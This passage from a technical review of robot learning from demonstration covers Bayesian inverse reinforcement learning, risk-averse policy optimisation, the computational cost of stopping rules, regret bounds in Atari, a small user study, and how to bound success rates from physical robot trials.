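where ψ measures how well the policy performs under reward R. High values of ψ are good, so CVaR here is the average over the worst 1 − α of the posterior, and the robot wants it to be as high as possible. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the robot considers only average performance and chooses the best policy for the posterior mean reward. At λ = 0, it considers only the worst cases.

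The robot can solve this as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient standard solvers. The main variables are the discounted numbers of times the robot takes each action in each state. The policy's value under any sampled reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and linear equations keep them consistent with the transition probabilities. CVaR adds one variable for a cut-off and, for each sampled reward, one for how far performance under that reward falls below the cut-off. Dividing the number for each action by the total for its state gives the policy, which may choose actions at random.

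Brown and colleagues solved this program for a grid of 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the posterior. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

The first test involved no demonstrations. A factory could repair an ageing machine or leave it alone. Under the prior, leaving it alone had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for older machines. With λ = 1, the policy never repaired the machine. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it always repaired the oldest machines and sometimes repaired those of intermediate age. Intermediate values of λ slightly lowered average performance but greatly improved results in the worst cases. However, the worst 1% of the 2,000 sampled rewards was only 20 samples, so the exact repair probabilities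 may depend on which rewards the robot sampled.

### Cautious compared with what?

BROIL's behaviour depends heavily on whether ψ measures the policy's value or the policy's value minus the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues compared the two measures on a grid where one demonstration avoided red cells but left the robot unsure what to do in the top right corner.

At λ = 0, the robot that measured its performance relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells entirely, while the robot that considered only its own value took a shortcut through one. The shortcut was also cautious, because white cells might carry almost as large a penalty as red ones, and the penalties would then add up over a long detour. Red was the greater risk for the robot that compared itself with the demonstrator, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells.

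Both versions of BROIL outperformed two older methods, maximum entropy IRL and a worst-case method called LPAL. Because those methods match the demonstrator's feature counts, their policies sometimes wandered instead of heading for the goal. The comparison favoured BROIL, since it scored all policies under the same posterior that BROIL uses for optimisation, not under a separate true reward. The researchers also removed LPAL's usual assumption that the designers know which features are good, so LPAL could do little more than match the demonstrator's feature counts. They state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

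Regret relative to the demonstrator also differs from the regret in the definition of sufficiency. In the two-route task, the demonstrator took the detour once. BROIL then always takes the detour, for any λ and either measure. It never does worse than the demonstrator, so its CVaR relative to the demonstrator is zero. But it still loses 2 compared with the best policy if the penalty for red is 2. To lower the bound that the stopping rule uses, ψ would have to be the policy's value minus the optimal value under each sampled reward. The same linear program could handle this, because the optimal values are constants.

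### Same demonstrations, different verdicts

The following table compares three policies after one detour, when costs of 2, 4 and 8 have probabilities of 0.074, 0.312 and 0.613.

| Policy | Regret if red costs 2 | Regret if red costs 4 | Regret if red costs 8 | Average regret | 0.95-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.45 | 4 |
| Always the detour | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 2 |
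| The detour two times out of three, at random | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.92 | 1.33 |

With a limit of 1.5, the demonstration is sufficient for the random mixture but not for either fixed route. The mixture meets the limit because it spreads the loss across two possible rewards, but its average regret is six times that of the detour. It also does not prevent a bad outcome on a particular day, because if the penalty for red is 8, the robot still takes the short route one time in three and loses 4 whenever it does.

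A second demonstration would remove the need for this compromise. If the demonstrator takes the detour again, the 0.95-VaR of always taking it drops to 0. If the demonstrator takes the short route instead, the most probable cost of red becomes 4, with probability 0.67. Both routes are optimal at that cost, so the MAP policy could take either. The short route would be wrong only if red costs 8, which now has probability 0.047, so its 0.95-VaR is 0 and the robot can stop. The detour would be wrong if red costs 2, which has probability 0.28, so its 0.95-VaR is 2 and the robot asks for another demonstration, even though the posterior is the same whichever route it chooses.

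## Tasks too large for exact planning

The stopping rule relies on the robot being able to quickly find the best policy for any reward. This is easy on a grid of 25 cells, but in a video game it can take hours of training for each reward. The robot has to plan for every reward that its sampler proposes, and it starts again after each demonstration.

### The cost of one check

Brown and Niekum's sampler took 10,000 steps and had to solve a planning problem at each one. With the same settings, a robot that follows the pseudocode of Trinh and colleagues would then plan once for the most probable reward and once for each of the 495 samples it keeps. One sufficiency check would therefore require 10,496 solves, plus 990 policy evaluations. If the robot checks after each demonstration and stops after 17, it will have solved about 178,000 planning problems, which takes about three minutes at a millisecond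 each. Saving the optimal values during sampling would avoid the last 496 solves in each check but not the first 10,000.

The same procedure is impractical for Atari video games. A single sample takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, according to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 11 years. Each step starts from the previous one, so the robot cannot divide a single walk among several machines.

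Restarting the sampler after every demonstration is common. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes experiments that did so with 100 warm-up steps and 200 samples, generally thinned to 50. Fifty is fewer than the 59 independent samples needed to bound the 0.95-VaR with 95% confidence. A robot could instead keep its old samples and multiply each one's weight by the likelihood of the new demonstration. This requires no planning if the robot has saved the optimal values. But after several demonstrations, a few samples would carry most of the weight, and the robot would have to run the sampler again.

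### Sampling values instead of rewards

Finding the optimal values for a reward is slow, but finding the reward for a set of optimal values is quick. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available in the next state, gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the best action in the next state

On the mud grid, moving up from the start has a value of −4.095 if the detour is optimal, and the best value from the cell above is −3.439. The reward for the start cell is therefore −4.095 + 0.9 × 3.439 = −1, the reward for pavement.

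ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses this shortcut. It proposes optimal values instead of rewards, calculates the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from them, and derives the reward only to calculate its prior probability. Because these calculations are simple, ValueWalk can also compute how the posterior changes as each value changes. It uses these gradients to propose large moves that are still likely to be accepted.

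The following table gives the time in seconds per effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

To draw 495 effective samples on a task with 144 states, PolicyWalk would need about 34 hours and ValueWalk just over six minutes. Using gradients alone would reduce PolicyWalk's time to about two and a half hours.

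These grids had a separate unknown reward for each state. The shortcut is harder to use when the reward has only a few weights, as it does in most work on sufficiency. With four terrain weights and 144 states, almost any set of values the sampler proposed would imply a reward that those weights cannot produce. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used ValueWalk in experiments where every state had its own random reward, but PolicyWalk in a more structured environment.

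For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that estimates the optimal values. In the experiments, it calculated rewards only for recorded transitions and treated the observed next state as the only possible one. Training took between 2 and 19 hours on three control tasks, including lunar lander. Trinh and colleagues' agent needed about six trajectories in continuous tasks. If it ran a check of that length after each trajectory, the six checks would take between 12 hours and almost five days.

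Each ValueWalk sample includes the optimal values for its reward, which are needed to compute the regret bound. The robot would only have to evaluate its own policy under the same reward. The experiments measured the learned policies' performance but did not include this evaluation.

### Fitting a distribution to the posterior

Variational methods are faster because they fit a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, instead of sampling from the exact posterior. They adjust the distribution's parameters to fit the demonstrations and the prior as well as possible. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Chan and van der Schaar, introduced AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, and the other estimates the value of each action. A penalty keeps the two roughly consistent with the Bellman equation. AVRIL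 took one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours.

QVIRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, instead fits a distribution over the optimal values. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the value of each action. The network also estimates how strongly different values are correlated, because the value of one state depends on the values of the states that follow it. QVIRL then uses the Bellman equation to derive a distribution over rewards.

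In a calibration test on random grids, Bajgar and colleagues gave each method five demonstrations of five steps. They also scored the learned policies under the true reward, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an optimal one. These scores convert directly into normalised regret.

| Method | States whose true reward lies in the 90% interval | Average normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 0.25 |
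| QVIRL | 90% | 0.29 |
| AVRIL | 52% | 1.22 |

The regrets are for policies that maximise the average reward under each method's posterior. AVRIL's policy was worse than random, but the developers of its competitors ran the comparison. They adapted AVRIL to use the known transition probabilities and tuned the strength of its consistency penalty on separate grids. On a 3 by 3 grid, raising that strength from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the uncertainty to almost nothing in eight of nine states, while lowering it to 0.1 returned the posterior to the prior. A robot could therefore stop asking for demonstrations far too early with the strength at 0.5, and might never stop with it at 0.1.

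A regret bound depends on unlikely combinations of rewards across many states, so QVIRL can be well calibrated for single states and still give a poor bound. Bajgar and colleagues also chose policies for their average return over the worst 10% of the posterior, then scored them under ValueWalk's samples. ValueWalk's policy scored 62.1 on this measure and QVIRL's scored 49.7, barely above the 49.0 of the QVIRL policy chosen without regard to risk. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean, which matters because a 0.95-VaR bound depends on the tail.

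QVIRL can handle much larger tasks than the grids. It learned two Atari games from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations each, with scores close to those of a leading imitation method that has no posterior. In lunar lander, Bajgar and colleagues combined it with ActiveVaR, which ranks possible questions by a bound on regret. The agent began with one trajectory. For each question, it chose a starting state from 100 candidates and received ten more steps of demonstration. It learned substantially faster than it did with random questions. The regret estimates were therefore useful for choosing questions, but Bajgar and colleagues did not check whether the estimates were high enough to serve as bounds.

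### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Brown and colleagues avoided planning during inference by asking for different information. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from rankings of recorded trajectories. If τᵢ and τⱼ are two trajectories, the probability that someone ranks τⱼ higher is

P(τⱼ above τᵢ | R) = exp(βR(τⱼ)) / (exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ)))

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. In the two-route task, ranking the detour above the short route has a probability of 0.12 if red costs 2, exactly the probability of choosing the detour under the softmax model. But the ranking formula compares only recorded trajectories, so the robot does not have to work out what the demonstrator could have done instead. Someone does have to record the short route.

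The method also needs features, which nobody writes by hand for Atari screens, so Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to summarise four consecutive frames in 64 numbers. To make these numbers informative, they trained the network to rank trajectories, identify the action between two moments, predict what would follow, estimate the time between two moments and reconstruct the screen. They then froze the network and treated the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, so the sampler had to explore only 64 weights.

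The robot adds up the features along each demonstration once. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, it can then calculate all the returns under a proposed reward with 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications and compare the 66 possible pairs. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, or 3 milliseconds per sample. Training a policy for ten hours takes 12 million times as long as drawing one sample.

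Rankings are most informative when the trajectories differ in quality. On 100 random 6 by 6 grids, Bayesian REX had an average regret of 1.78 with two ranked random trajectories, compared with 0.04 for standard Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations. With ten trajectories each, both had a regret of about 0.02. When the researchers used only optimal demonstrations and ranked them above automatically generated random behaviour, Bayesian REX's regret levelled off at 0.034, while standard Bayesian IRL reached 0.006 with 30 demonstrations.

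On five Atari games, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored higher on average than the best demonstration. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, they averaged about 390 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the racing game Enduro, policies scored 135 when trained on the most probable reward and 488 when trained on the average reward. Two tables in the appendix swap the labels for these two rewards, but a separate evaluation there supports the labeling used here.

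Even with such a fast sampler, the robot has to train its own policy before each check. If training takes ten hours, checking after each of 12 demonstrations would take five days.

### Policies that exploit the inferred reward

To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues ran it 100 times, averaged its feature totals and multiplied the averages by each sampled weight vector. They used the 5th percentile of the resulting returns as their 95% lower bound. They did not choose a lower return to allow for the limited number of samples.

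They applied the bound to four policies saved at different stages of training and to a policy that took no action. In some games, doing nothing scores no points but keeps the game running for a very long time. The following table compares the no-action policy with the best of the four saved policies and, for Breakout, also with the policy learned from the most probable reward.

| Game and policy | Average score | Average length in steps | Average predicted return | 95% lower bound |
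|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, saved policy | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, no action | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, saved policy | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, learned policy | 401 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout, no action | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest, saved policy | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, no action | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

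In the shooting game Beam Rider, doing nothing had the highest average predicted return, but the lower bound showed that this policy was risky. In Seaquest, the bound failed completely. The predicted return works out to about 0.025 per step for both policies, so doing nothing looked 44 times better only because the game lasted 44 times longer. Better demonstrations had also tended to last longer, and almost all the sampled reward functions rewarded survival.

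The prior may have made this worse. Brown and colleagues excluded rewards that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return, arguing that this only shifts the returns and does not affect the rankings. But adding a constant to the reward at every step increases the returns of longer trajectories more, so it can change the rankings.

In Breakout, choosing a policy by its bound would have meant rejecting by far the best one. The demonstrations had never reached the upper rows of bricks, so it was reasonable to give some probability to hitting them being bad. After the researchers added one ranked run of the learned policy and one of doing nothing, the lower bound was 289.1 for the learned policy and −13.5 for doing nothing. In Seaquest, adding one ranked segment of doing nothing reduced that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. These corrections depended on someone suspecting that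 doing nothing might earn a high predicted return.

Performance is harder to bound reliably for policies trained on an inferred reward, because training favors behavior that the reward overvalues. Over 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, a policy trained with Bayesian REX scored 649 points and had a lower bound of 38.1. A policy trained on the true score earned 2,135 points, but its lower bound was only 19.5. A stopping rule has to assess policies like the first one, because the robot trains on its own estimate of the reward.

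### Return instead of regret

Bayesian REX bounds return rather than regret in these games because it never computes the best possible return for each sampled reward. A return of 25 in Seaquest can help rank a policy against others, but it cannot show how much better the best policy would be.

Return can also be certain when regret is not. In the two-route task, the detour has a return of −6 whether the penalty for red is 2, 4 or 8. The robot's return is therefore certain before it sees any demonstration, but its regret could be 0 or 2.

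Comparing the robot with a baseline or the demonstrator takes much less computation than computing regret, because the robot needs the feature counts of only two policies and can reuse them for every sampled reward. Improvement over a baseline therefore suits large tasks better than normalised regret, despite its problems with negative values and added constants. However, neither comparison gives a bound on regret.

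A robot could bound its regret on an Atari game, but this would take a lot of computation. It could draw 59 independent rewards from the fast posterior, train a policy for each, and use the largest regret as its bound on the 0.95-VaR. At ten hours per policy, this would take 590 hours on one processor, or ten hours on 59 processors, because the training runs are independent. The trained policies might not be optimal, in which case the robot would underestimate the best possible return and therefore its regret.

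### Uncertainty outside the last layer

The feature network has about 139,000 parameters, based on the layer sizes that Brown and colleagues list. Bayesian REX treats these parameters as fixed and represents uncertainty only in the 64 weights applied to the network's output. If the network has not learned to distinguish a shot that hits from one that misses, no choice of those weights can reward hits more than misses. More samples would not reveal the problem, because every sample uses the same features. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior quickly and the rankings are accurate.

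Training several complete networks can reveal some uncertainty about features. Brown and colleagues tried an ensemble of five, each with different starting parameters and training excerpts. In Seaquest, the ensemble correctly gave a policy that does nothing by far the lowest bound, but it ranked the worst saved policy above the three better ones. It seems to have penalised long games instead of rewarding them. They also tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network to produce varying predictions. In Seaquest, dropout wrongly ranked the do-nothing policy above the best saved policy, with lower bounds of 10,478.5 and 214.2 respectively.

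### No test of the full stopping rule

None of these experiments tests the full stopping rule on an Atari game. In a full test, the agent would collect demonstrations, retrain, calculate a bound and decide when to stop, but the Atari experiments evaluated only finished policies. The largest tasks on which Trinh and colleagues tested the rule were lunar lander and lavaworld.

Running 100 trials of such a test would take 12,000 hours on one processor if each trial had 12 checks and each check followed ten hours of training. That excludes the time needed to compute the bounds. The experimenters also would not know the exact optimum for the true reward, which in Atari is the game score, so they could measure regret only against the best policy they had found.

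## Human teachers and trials on physical robots

In most of the tests so far, computer programs gave the demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues also tried their stopping rule with 11 people, aged 18 to 55, recruited on a university campus. The participants taught a simulated robot through an online interface, so the study did not test the rule on a physical robot.

### Eleven people and three stopping rules

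Each participant completed six rounds, one for each pairing of task (grid or driving) and stopping rule (Bayesian, convergence or validation-set). The Bayesian rule used a limit of 0.3 on normalised regret with α = 0.95. The convergence rule had a patience of three demonstrations, and the validation-set rule held out every fifth demonstration. Participants did not know which rule was running.

On the grid, participants saw the reward as colour-coded weights and had to guide the robot to the goal quickly while avoiding low-reward cells. In the driving task, they set their own weights for the three lanes, collisions and driving on dirt. They demonstrated one action at a time until the robot reported that it had enough demonstrations. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the learned policy matched the policy or reward they had intended.

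| | Bayesian rule | Convergence rule | Validation-set rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The Bayesian rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both tasks. On a 25-cell grid, 22% is five or six actions. The rule also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than it had with simulated demonstrators at the same limit. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative actions, whereas the program picked states at random. That is plausible, but some early stops could also have been false declarations. The study does not report the true regret of the policies that people taught, although the researchers could have calculated it from the numerical reward that each participant worked from.

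In the simulated grid and driving tasks, the convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the Bayesian rule, but in the user study it needed two to three times as many. One possible reason is that an informative demonstration is more likely to change the policy, and every change restarts the count.

Participants' mistakes may have delayed the validation-set rule. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal on the grid and 8% in the driving task. If the robot sees 16 demonstrations on the grid and holds out three, there is a 36% chance that at least one held-out demonstration is a mistake. If one is, the robot can pass only if its policy repeats the mistake. The Bayesian rule's softmax model allows for occasional mistakes.

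The size of the saving depends on the settings. Trinh and colleagues used the middle setting they had tested for each rule, not settings that gave equally good policies. The convergence rule would have stopped earlier with a patience of one, and the Bayesian rule would have stopped later with a regret limit of 0.1.

The study is also a weak test of robustness to human error, because at an error rate of 14%, five or six demonstrations contain less than one mistake on average. Some deviations in the driving task may not have been mistakes, since a participant may have driven exactly as they wanted but chosen weights that didn't match their preferences.

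### What the ratings can show

The Bayesian rule received the highest average rating in both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant (p was between 0.05 and 0.1). Trinh and colleagues suggest that participants used the rating scale differently from one another. Comparing each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings would have reduced this problem, but the study used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the ratings for the three rules as if they came from separate groups of people.

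Even in a paired comparison, at least ten of the 11 participants would have had to prefer the same rule for the result to be significant at the 5% level under a sign test, which counts only how many people prefer each rule.

On the grid, the Bayesian rule's average rating is 0.84 points higher than the convergence rule's and 0.31 points higher than the validation-set rule's. If the margins published with the ratings are standard errors, the 95% intervals for these differences are about −0.2 to 1.8 and about −1.0 to 1.6. The number of ratings in these averages is unclear, because 11 whole-number ratings cannot average 4.31, 3.47 or 4.15.

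A rating also measures something other than regret, so no particular rating corresponds to a normalised regret of 0.3. A person can recognise a policy that ignores their wishes, even if the fault involves something the robot's features leave out. But they may overlook a bad action in a rarely visited cell, or give a lower rating for a harmless difference in route.

Eleven people are also too few to establish how often the robot stops too early. Even if the true regret had been within the limit for all of them, the long-run rate of false declarations could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The ratings show only that participants did not appear less satisfied after giving a third to a half as many demonstrations.

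### Counting successes on a physical robot

Trinh and colleagues say that putting their method on a physical robot requires integrating it with the robot's software and having a person available to demonstrate. Developers of current robot arms usually train a neural network by behaviour cloning from camera images instead, then run the robot and count its successes. To find out how many demonstrations are enough, they repeat this with larger and larger sets.

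In *FOMI*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations with a scissor-like handheld gripper, which lets a person record a task without a robot. They used the recordings to fine-tune π0.5, a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction. The four tasks were to move two fragile chips without breaking them, insert a tube, wash a dish and open a zipped pouch. The robot attempted each task 22 times. Average success was 42% with 25 demonstrations per task, 59% with 50 and 78% with 100. Success was still rising at 100, so the experiment does not show when more demonstrations would stop helping.

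*HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports a test with much larger sets of demonstrations, which were also recorded with a handheld device and used to fine-tune π0.5. The robot had to pick up a remote control and insert it into a storage box. The success rate rose from 37.5% with 400 demonstrations to 85% with 3,200, and was 82.5% with 6,400.

These numbers cannot be turned into a general requirement, because the source of the demonstrations also matters. For the same insertion task and model, about 300 demonstrations given by remote control of the robot in the test room produced 77.5% success, whereas the handheld demonstrations came from other places. In another *HiFi-UMI* experiment, a different model did better with 800 demonstrations of the insertion task after pretraining on 4,000 hours of handheld recordings than with 3,200 demonstrations and no pretraining.

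The time needed to record a demonstration also depends on the method. Shen and colleagues' operators recorded about 17.8 successful demonstrations in ten minutes with the handheld gripper and 8.4 by controlling the robot remotely. At those rates, half an hour yields roughly 50 handheld or 25 remote-controlled demonstrations. The policy trained on 50 handheld demonstrations succeeded in 59% of runs, and the one trained on 25 remote-controlled demonstrations succeeded in 70.5%. With 88 runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

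### How precisely 40 runs measure success

Each point in the insertion experiment comes from 40 runs. With 800 demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 26 of them, or 65%, but another 40 runs would probably give a different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of runs, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

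with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 26 successes in 40 runs, this is (0.698 ± 0.155) / 1.096, so the observed result is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 78%. The following table applies the formula to the whole curve.

| Demonstrations | Successes in 40 runs | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15 | 37.5% | 24% to 53% |
| 800 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| 1,600 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
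| 3,200 | 34 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| 6,400 | 33 | 82.5% | 68% to 91% |

The improvement from 400 to 800 demonstrations is larger than chance would normally produce, but the flattening after 3,200 is much less certain. A 95% interval for the change between 3,200 and 6,400 runs from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 14, so the extra demonstrations may have helped considerably. *HiFi-UMI* accordingly limits its claim of a plateau to "the resolution of our 40-rollout evaluation", where a rollout is a single run.

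Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. If two policies each succeed around 80% of the time, measuring the difference between them to within five percentage points takes about 500 runs of each. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* cites work by Vincent and colleagues (2024) and Snyder and colleagues (2025, 2026) on bounding and comparing success rates from few trials.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* also measured the variation directly by testing the same trained policies twice on the same ten arrangements of objects. Across 12 pairs of tests, the number of successes differed by two out of ten on average, and a third of the individual outcomes changed. When two policies are tested ten times each, chance is a plausible explanation for any difference smaller than about six successes.

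### Why more demonstrations can appear to make a robot worse

The task in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* was to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The table shows successes in 40 runs for three of the four policies. ACT is a small network trained from scratch, while π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA are pretrained.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
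| 25 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 | 14 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 | 15 |

SmolVLA's success rate fell with more than 50 demonstrations because the arm more often failed to start. In the recordings, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving, and the policy seems to have learned to stay still. When the arm did start, it succeeded in 66% of runs with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200.

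The fourth policy, Diffusion Policy, had the same problem. Trained on the original recordings, it failed to start in 106 of 110 runs. After the researcher cut the idle opening from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150. An agent that inferred a reward from the original recordings could make a similar error by treating the idle opening as evidence that the demonstrator valued waiting.

Even with the trimmed recordings, Diffusion Policy's success rate dropped from 50% with 50 demonstrations to 20% with 100. Much of that drop came from one of the two models trained on 100 demonstrations, which failed all 20 of its runs, while the other succeeded in six of ten. The two models differed only in the random choices made during training.

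The amount of training also complicates the comparison. Each policy trained for the same number of steps whatever the size of its dataset, so training on 200 demonstrations used each image about 17 times less often than training on 12. The π0.5 curve may be flat because the extra demonstrations added nothing, or because training ended before the model had learned from them. The training method could also matter more than the number of demonstrations. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 runs when the researcher trained only a small set of added weights, compared with 130 of 200 when he trained the whole part that produces movements.

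Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025), in *RoboManipBaselines*, trained three policies on three simulated tasks with different numbers of demonstrations, five times each, and found similarly uneven curves. Success often did not rise steadily with more demonstrations, and sometimes it fell. They suggest that the greater variety of movements in a larger dataset does not always help. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because repeated training runs in their main simulated comparison gave very different results. For example, ACT averaged 45% success on a ring-moving task, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

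A developer who stops at the first flat or falling point may therefore stop too early. Looking at where runs fail can help. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper away from the ball. With 25 or 50, it reached the ball in most runs but often lost its grip, and with 100 it rarely missed the ball or lost its grip. π0.5 reached the ball in almost every run from 25 demonstrations onwards but kept dropping it or knocking it away. More demonstrations of how to approach the ball would probably not help that policy much.

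### Using trials to decide when to stop

A sufficiency test based on physical runs needs a required success rate, a confidence level and a number of runs. Suppose the user requires a true success rate of at least 80%, with 95% confidence, and the robot makes 40 runs. It has to succeed in at least 37, because a policy with a true rate of 80% would reach 37 successes less than 3% of the time.

With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 runs and would pass. With 200, it succeeded in 35 and would fail, although the two results are statistically indistinguishable. A failed test therefore means only that the runs have not established the required success rate, which the policy may still meet.

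Those 40 runs also combined four separately trained models, while a user normally deploys one. Of the four models trained on 100 demonstrations, three succeeded in all ten of their runs and the fourth succeeded in seven. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, so a user would need to test the chosen model further.

Repeated testing adds to the risk of error here too. If the true success rate stayed just below 80% through five rounds of training, a robot that needed 37 successes to pass each round would have about a 13% chance of passing at least once. Requiring 38 successes reduces this to about 4%. Retraining produces a new policy, so runs from different rounds cannot simply be pooled.

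To show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the robot needs 59 runs without a failure. Showing at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299. These are also the minimum numbers of independent posterior samples for bounding the 0.95- and 0.99-VaR, because the calculation is the same. Unlike posterior samples, which take computing time, runs take time on the robot. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, each run lasted up to 30 seconds and resetting the objects took another 20, so 299 runs would take about four hours.

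### Trials compared with posterior bounds

An advantage of trials is that they need no model of the demonstrator, so the success count does not depend on β, a prior over rewards or a list of features. The count also includes the effects of poor lighting, slipping grippers and software delays, which a regret calculation misses unless its model of the environment represents them. A bound computed for SmolVLA in a simulator where the arm always started would not have predicted the 94 of 200 runs in which the physical arm never started.

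Someone still has to decide what counts as success. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, one person recorded the demonstrations, ran the robot and scored the results, knowing which policy was running. A later check against the recordings found errors in 27 of 1,340 runs and reduced the number of successes from 473 to 463. *HiFi-UMI* describes a stricter procedure, in which one person launched the policy and another arranged the objects. The policies ran in random order, and a result had to remain stable for at least two seconds to count as a success.

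A success count can also omit part of what the demonstrator wants. A robot that scrapes the table on its way to the basket still counts as a success if it delivers the ball. Shen and colleagues counted any broken chip as a failure, but they had to anticipate that problem. Regret can in principle account for every such problem, if the robot has a feature for it. It also measures how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, whereas a success rate of 75% might reflect poor learning or hardware that cannot do the task more reliably.

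Test conditions have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will be used. A confidence interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for a change of room, object or operator. The ten arrangements in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* all lay within the area that the demonstrations covered, so even a perfect score would not show how the robot performs outside it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that deployed robots must handle open-ended variation, conditions unlike those in training, and compounding errors.

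The robot can calculate the posterior bound without a judge, before it first attempts the task. If it knows the map of a new environment and the inferred reward still applies, it can recalculate the bound without anyone physically rearranging the room. But the bound's stated confidence depends on the assumed models of the demonstrator and the environment. A physical trial can reveal errors in those assumptions that more computation would not.

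A designer could use the bound on regret to decide when a policy is worth testing, then check the policy with physical runs. If the bound is low but the robot often fails, the model is probably missing something. None of these studies combined the two methods. Those with physical robots computed no such bound, and Trinh and colleagues tested theirs only in simulation.

Physical trials alone soon become impractical for rare and serious failures. To show with 95% confidence that a robot drops a patient in fewer than one in 1,000 lifts, its operators would need 2,995 lifts under realistic conditions, with no drops and no retraining of the policy. They could use a dummy, but then the result would depend on how closely the dummy behaves like a patient.
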